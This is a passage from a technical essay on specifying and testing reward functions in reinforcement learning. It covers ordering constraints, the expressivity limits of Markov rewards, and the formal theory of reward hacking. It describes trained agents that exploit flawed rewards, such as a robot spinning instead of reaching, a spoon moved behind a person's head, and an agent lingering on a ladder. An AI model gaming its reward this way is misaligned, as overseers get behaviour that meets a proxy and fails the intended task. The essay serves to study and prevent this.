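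When outcomes depend on chance, the true reward function can fail a constraint even if the trajectories are complete. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of paying 1,000. Buying one loses 0.9 on average, but a buyer who wins has a return of 999, while someone who doesn't buy has 0. A person who judges trajectories by the decisions in them prefers not buying to buying and winning, and the true reward fails that constraint. The regret for buying, measured in expected return, is 0.9 whether the ticket wins or loses.

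The designer can ask people to judge only the outcome, but ranking outcomes doesn't test whether a risk is worth taking. In a proof by Knox and colleagues, an agent can choose a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. If the prize is positive, winning ranks above the safe option and losing ranks below it, but the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10. To test that decision, the designer should compare the expected returns of the two options.

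Wording alone may not be enough to get the right kind of judgement. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit in the delivery game. They asked which path people would prefer to start with, hoping to focus them on the rewards along the path and where the van ended up. Instead, people shifted significantly towards judging the quality of the decision.

### Orderings that need a memory

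Labels can be correct and consistent, and still describe an ordering that no Markov reward function produces. Suppose a car drives along two stretches of road and chooses the left lane (L) or the right lane (R) for each. Either lane is fine, but switching is bad, so LL and RR should both score higher than LR. If the state doesn't record the car's lane, the whole reward function consists of two numbers, r(L) and r(R). Without discounting, the constraints are

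LL above LR: r(L) + r(L) > r(L) + r(R), so r(L) > r(R)

RR above LR: r(R) + r(R) > r(L) + r(R), so r(R) > r(L)

No two numbers can satisfy both comparisons. Discounting doesn't help, because it only multiplies both sides of the inequality remaining from the first comparison by the same factor.

The conflict disappears if the state includes the previous action. The reward function can then give 1 for repeating that action and 0 otherwise, so LL and RR return 1 and LR returns 0. The agent should also have access to the previous action, since otherwise it may not be able to tell which action will earn the reward.

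*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* proves the general result with a task in which an agent passes through two states and should take a different action, a or b, in each. The good trajectories are ab and ba, and the bad ones are aa and bb. Together, the two good trajectories contain each action once in each state, and so do the two bad ones. The good returns therefore have the same total as the bad returns under any discount factor, so it is impossible for both good trajectories to outscore both bad ones.

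*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* also reports similar cases in small random environments, typically with four states and three actions. The researchers chose sets of acceptable policies at random and checked whether any reward function could make exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no such reward function. Random sets are probably less orderly than what people want, though, and the experiments did not cover orderings of trajectories.

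According to a later paper, *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), a Markov reward can express exactly those preferences over policies that satisfy five conditions. Four are the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions under which a person's choices amount to maximising an expected value. The fifth, temporal γ-indifference, means roughly that adding the same first step to two possible futures multiplies the difference in their value by γ and changes nothing else. Someone who dislikes changing lanes violates it, because they prefer the left lane after driving in the left lane, but the right lane after driving in the right.

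Adding memory can greatly increase the number of states. With two actions to choose from, remembering the last ten choices requires up to 1,024 versions of every state. A reward machine, which is a reward function with a small built-in memory, can need far fewer because it stores only a relevant fact, such as whether the car has changed lanes. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines can produce some orderings of policies that Markov rewards cannot.

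Replacing the reward with logical rules has a different limitation. Linear temporal logic is a formal language for requirements such as "never crash" and "eventually arrive". According to the same paper, in a deterministic environment, a formula can only divide deterministic policies into those that satisfy it and those that don't, so it can't rank both arriving above staying parked and staying parked above crashing.

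### Can any reward function satisfy the whole set?

For a finite environment, a designer can check whether a suitable Markov reward exists. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for this that uses linear programming, like the search for redundant comparisons. Here the features are counts of how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted, and the weights are the unknown rewards. The program maximizes the margin, ε, by which the rewards satisfy every constraint. The rewards need upper and lower limits, or ε could grow without limit. If the largest ε is positive, the rewards that produce it satisfy every constraint; otherwise, no Markov reward function does.

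In the lane example, the counts for (L, R) are (2, 0) for LL, (0, 2) for RR and (1, 1) for LR. Subtracting the worse trajectory from the better one gives (1, −1) for the first constraint and (−1, 1) for the second. These add up to (0, 0), so the two differences in return must also add up to 0, which is impossible if both are positive. Every infeasible set contains a conflict of this sort, although it may involve more constraints and count some of them more than once. By finding the conflict, the designer learns which comparisons to reconsider.

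The check is fast only if rewards can take any value within the limits. If they can only be 0 or 1, the corresponding problem for orderings of policies is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

The same check would have been useful for Lunar Lander, where the best learned reward function had a TAC of 0.88 on 148 comparisons. The problem is very small, with eight weights and 148 inequalities, and solving it would show whether the learning algorithm missed a set of weights that satisfies every comparison or no such set exists.

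The check is not very informative when the reward function is a flexible neural network that scores camera images. If every trajectory contains at least one image that appears in no other, a sufficiently flexible reward function can raise or lower each return separately. It can then produce any ordering without cycles, including one based on wrong labels.

Merging constraint sets can also create a conflict. Suppose people prefer fast driving on a dry road and slow driving on a wet one, but the state contains only the car's speed. Each set of comparisons is feasible by itself, but together they require fast driving to have both a higher and a lower reward than slow driving. Adding the road's condition to the state resolves the conflict.

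### What to check first

When a reward function fails an ordering test, it makes sense to look for the fault in this order:

1. Check the labels. The trajectories should be complete and begin in the same state, and a lucky result should not have reversed the merits of the two decisions. A second person can judge the failed pairs without seeing any returns. For automatic labels, the designer should watch the recordings, since a success flag can be wrong, as one probably was in CARD's Lift Cube task. It is also worth looking for cycles, such as A above B, B above C and C above A, which no reward function can satisfy even with unlimited memory.
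2. Check whether any reward function in the chosen class can satisfy the set. If a driving formula counts only distance and collisions, it gives the same return to two drives that differ only in whether the car ran a red light. No weights can separate them, so the formula needs another feature. If even an unrestricted function of the current state and action fails, the state needs more information, such as the previous action.
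3. Change the candidate reward function. By now the designer knows that a solution exists, and the linear program has already found one that can serve as a starting point.

The labels come first because the linear program accepts any ordering that some reward function can produce. It would accept the pair of clips in which the agent moves 2 steps closer or 2 steps further away, and could return as a solution the bonus of 3 that teaches the agent never to arrive.

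## Why a reward function can pass the test and still be hacked

If the labels are sound, a reward function that satisfies every constraint ranks the tested trajectories correctly. But training searches through far more behaviour than even a test with several thousand trajectories includes, and it keeps whatever earns the highest return, so the trained agent may do something that no constraint covers.

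### When two reward functions are hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave reward hacking its first formal definition. Write J for the expected return of a policy. The proxy and the true reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies, π₁ and π₂, such that

J_proxy(π₂) > J_proxy(π₁) and J_true(π₂) < J_true(π₁)

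This is a violated ordering constraint between policies instead of trajectories. The definition is more lenient than a strict constraint because it doesn't count a tie as hacking. For example, the cheat in SimHack that earns the same reward as an honest solution violates a strict constraint, but that pair alone doesn't make the reward hackable.

In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 per clean room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because it doesn't reverse the true ranking of any of the 28 pairs formed by the eight possible combinations of rooms.

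This changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, and only on nine days out of ten, while another cleans the kitchen every day. The proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom gives them expected returns of 0.9 and 0, but their true returns are 0.9 and 1, so the proxy is now hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that this is almost unavoidable.

### Policies as points

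The proof relies on counting how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. If F(s, a) is this visit count, then

J = sum of R(s, a) × F(s, a) over all states and actions

Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and expected return is linear in those coordinates. In two dimensions, policies with equal return under a given reward function lie on a straight line, and the lines for different returns are parallel. If the proxy's lines and the true reward's lines run in different directions, moving in some direction raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If a small step in that direction from one policy reaches another possible policy, the two form a reversed pair.

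Suppose a car makes a single choice between finishing its trip, staying parked and crashing, and a policy assigns a probability to each outcome. The true rewards are 1, 0 and −100, and the proxy's are 1, 0 and −1. Both rank the three outcomes in the same order, so the proxy passes all three constraints. But a policy that crashes 10% of the time and otherwise finishes has a proxy return of 0.8 and a true return of −9.1, so the proxy ranks it above staying parked and the true reward ranks it below. The same happens at every crash rate between about 1%, where the true return equals that of staying parked, and 50%, where the proxy return does. Changing the proxy's crash reward to −99 shrinks this range to between 0.990% and 1%, but only −100 eliminates it.

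The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, at least two actions, and no unreachable states. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that it includes some policy and every slight variation of that policy's action probabilities. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, either they are equivalent, meaning they rank the policies in the set in the same order, or at least one is trivial, meaning it gives all of those policies the same return.

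The set of all stochastic policies meets this condition, and so does the set of nearly deterministic policies. The set of policies whose return is within a fixed distance of the best also meets it, so ignoring bad policies doesn't help.

### The exception for finite sets

If the set of policies is finite, however, every true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is neither equivalent to it nor hackable. To find one, Skalse and colleagues gradually change the true reward into one that reverses the order of some pair of policies. They stop when the two policies tie, which must happen before the order reverses. For example, if the car can choose only the three corners, raising the reward for crashing from −100 to 0 makes crashing tie with staying parked, and finishing remains the best.

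*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original theorem left out: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one straight line. The case of two policies, whose visit counts always lie on a line, shows why the condition is necessary. If the true reward ranks one policy above the other, a proxy can only rank them the same way (making it equivalent), tie them (making it trivial) or reverse them (making it hackable).

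A constraint set is finite too, so reward functions that are not equivalent can all pass it. In the earlier driving example, the acceptable weights filled a wedge. More comparisons can narrow the wedge, but a finite number of strict inequalities can't reduce it to the single direction of the true weights. If the car can act at random, every other direction in the wedge ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true weights.

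Restricting the agent to deterministic policies makes the set of policies finite, but still too large to test. An agent that chooses one of four actions in each of 36 grid cells has about 5 × 10²¹ deterministic policies.

The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy is hackable if any change of policy raises the proxy return but lowers the true return, even if the loss is tiny or training would never find the change. With the crash reward at −99, the proxy is hackable, but raising the proxy return can never lower the true return by more than about 0.01. They suggest ignoring differences below some threshold. They also note that a policy with a low proxy return and a high true return is usually less worrying, since training is unlikely to discover it.

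### High accuracy on the wrong trajectories

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show how easily training can find a reward function that passes the test and can still be hacked. They recorded simulated robots following an expert policy with different amounts of random noise, and used the true reward to label which trajectory in each pair was better. A neural network learned a reward function from 52,326 comparisons, the number of pairs in a set of 324 trajectories. They then trained new agents on the learned reward and on the true one.

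| Task | Test comparisons in the right order | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

On all three tasks, agents trained on the learned reward had a higher return under that reward than agents trained on the true reward. On the reaching task, the returns were 45.0 and 3.4. By Ng's test, the fault is in the reward function rather than the learning algorithm.

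A robot that was supposed to reach a target instead folded its arm and spun very fast. The learned reward correctly ranked a trajectory with a folded arm below one that reached the target, but gave a very high return to folding and spinning together. The reward network's inputs included joint angles and speeds, which don't affect the true reward. Removing such inputs greatly improved the robot's performance but only slightly improved test accuracy. Some other reward models in the study had over 99% accuracy and still produced poor agents.

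None of the three learned rewards would pass a strict test of every comparison, but even a perfect score might not have helped. In the feeding task, the robot approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the recordings. The learned reward depended on the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, rather than on the distance between them. Let d be how far the spoon is in front of the mouth in centimetres, negative if it is behind. As long as d is never negative, rewards of −d and −|d| are identical, so no comparison of trajectories from the front can distinguish them. At 30 cm behind the mouth, however, −d is 30 and −|d| is −30, so an agent that maximises −d will move the spoon behind the person's head.

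Held-out trajectories from the same source can't reveal this fault either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that an exploit can be present from the start, so over-optimisation is not the only sign of hacking, and that the behaviour an algorithm finds depends on its search procedure and budget. A reward function that looks safe with a weak algorithm may therefore fail with a stronger one.

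### When staying on the way beats arriving

A reward function can be almost right and still make the worst possible behaviour optimal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an environment with three states: a common state with a reward of 0, a means state with a reward of −1, and a goal state with a large reward M. In the common state, an agent that tries to move on reaches the means state with a small probability, ε, at each step. From the means state it can move to the goal state or stay. From the goal state it always returns to the common state.

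Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. An agent that always tries to move on takes 100 steps on average to leave the common state, then spends one step at the means and one at the goal. It earns 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. An agent that stays at the means earns −1 per step, which is the lowest possible average. The table shows what happens when the proxy's reward is wrong only for the means.

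| Proxy reward for the means | Proxy average for moving on | Proxy average for staying at the means | True average of the proxy's best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (correct) | 0.97 | −1 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | 1.03 | 5 | −1 |

An error of 2 on a scale up to 100 is enough to make staying at the means the best policy. An ordering test on short trajectories could miss this error. Suppose the proxy reward for the means is 5, and two trajectories start there, one that stays and one that moves on. Over 10 steps, moving on earns at least 105 and staying earns 50, so the proxy passes. Over 50 steps, moving on earns about 150 on average and staying earns 250, so the proxy fails.

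Marklund and colleagues are concerned with a particular kind of error, in which the proxy mixes the reward of a state with its value, meaning how promising the future looks from there:

proxy = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

In the example with M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a β of just over 2% already makes staying at the means optimal. They prove that for any fixed β above 0, however small, the same happens if M is large enough and ε small enough. (Adding the change in value from one step to the next would be harmless, because that is potential-based shaping. Here the agent receives the value again at every step it stays.)

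Such a mixture can come from people's comparisons of clips. Their expectations about what happens next affect which clip they prefer, and a training method that ignores this builds some of the value into the learned reward. With unlimited comparisons of single steps that link all the states, the learned reward becomes the value plus a constant. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, the best policy is then to stay at the means for any M above about 1.01. Constraints built from the same kind of labels would not reveal the problem, because the learned reward agrees with those labels.

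The proof covers only the three-state environment, but something similar has happened in a video game. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent from a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues that played *Montezuma's Revenge* using a learned reward. The agent had to cross a ladder to get a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The learned reward was high when the agent climbed the ladder, and completing the level would have ended the game.

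### Adding the exploits that training finds

The practical reply is to let training reveal the exploits. The designer trains an agent, labels any exploit trajectory it produces as worse than an acceptable one, adds the pair to the constraint set, corrects the reward function and trains again. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* automates this process and measures whether it works:

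1. Train an agent on the current reward function.
2. Collect trajectories from this agent and from a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations.
3. Ask which trajectory is better in pairs that contain one of each.
4. Train a neural network that adds a correction to the original reward at each step, so that the returns fit all the labels collected so far.
5. Repeat with the corrected reward.

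The loss adds two penalties to the usual cross-entropy. One discourages corrections on pairs that the original reward already ranked correctly. The other discourages raising the reward of the better trajectory in a misranked pair, so the network mostly lowers the reward of the worse one. This is a suitable correction for exploits, which usually arise because the reward for some behaviour is too high. Both penalties weaken over the rounds in case the original reward has other faults.

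The experiments used four tasks where the original reward was known to cause hacking.

| Task | Fault in the original reward | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway traffic | rewards average speed | automated cars block a slip road so that others can't join |
| Pandemic rules | omits the political cost of lockdowns | strict rules continue when infections are low |
| Insulin dosing | puts the cost of treatment first | the patient's health suffers |
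| Watering tomatoes | tomatoes look watered when the agent visits a sprinkler | some tomatoes stay dry |

The method reduced the damage on all four tasks, and its agents eventually earned a higher true return than the reference policy on each. After only two corrections, they clearly outperformed every alternative method on three tasks and matched the best one on traffic. Each result is an average over three training runs.

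The choice of pairs mattered. A competing method also learned a correction to the original reward, but it selected the trajectories on which its networks disagreed most and didn't use a reference policy. It did worse, and even with the new loss it needed more labels on most tasks. A label seems more useful when it compares a likely exploit with an acceptable alternative than when it compares two versions of the same bad behaviour.

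These results come from simulated labels, which a program generated from the true reward with some random error, because real experts would have cost too much. An insulin trajectory lasts 5,760 steps, and it is unclear how reliably a doctor could choose between two of them.

Agents were then trained on the repaired rewards for longer than during the repair. On the traffic and pandemic tasks, they did as well or better with the extra training. On insulin dosing, performance eventually got worse again, so the repair had been good enough only for the amount of training used to find the exploits.

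The theoretical guarantee applies only if the trained policy stops changing from one round to the next. In that case, the trained policy is at least as good as the reference policy, and the repaired reward and the true reward are unhackable relative to those two policies. The proof also assumes that every trajectory from one policy is compared with every trajectory from the other, that the labels are based on regret and contain no errors, and that the repaired reward fits all of them. Even then, the guarantee does not cover a third policy that a longer search might find.

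### How far does one correction reach?

One exploit can remove a whole family of faults if the reward has a simple form. Suppose the feeding robot's reward is −a·d − b·|d|, with a = 1 and b = 0 at first. Training finds the exploit with the spoon 30 cm behind the mouth. Requiring this position to score lower than the mouth itself gives

0 > 30a − 30b

and therefore b > a. This also makes every other position behind the mouth score lower than the mouth. A neural network could satisfy the same constraint by lowering the reward only around 30 cm, in which case the next agent might stop at 20 cm. The designer would then need another round, and perhaps many more.

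*Repairing Reward Functions* shows that a few rounds of repair can help a lot, but there are reasons to doubt that the exploits will run out. Closing the known loopholes can leave others open, as with the patched agent benchmarks described earlier. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) predicts that hardening evaluations will bring diminishing returns unless the evaluations keep developing along with the models. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that the persistence of hacking despite repeated patching suggests a structural cause. Skalse and colleagues' theorem supports this view, although it doesn't show that the remaining exploits are as harmful or as easy to find as the first ones.

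Each round requires a training run and a new set of labels, so five rounds take about five times as much training as a single attempt. Checking the growing constraint set still takes little compute. Short runs, smaller models and hand-written exploits can reduce the computation needed for the search, but a short run may stop before an exploit appears. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the proxy and true returns rose together until the true return suddenly collapsed. A run that ended before the collapse would have produced no exploit to label.

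If the designer has to optimise the reward function to find the next constraint, the test no longer takes place before training. A brief search can still be worthwhile before an expensive final run, as long as the designer treats it as a small training run and takes the same precautions against harm. After the final run, the designer has to examine the agent, since it may have found behaviour that the earlier searches missed. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards only to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting, then validating that policy before deployment.
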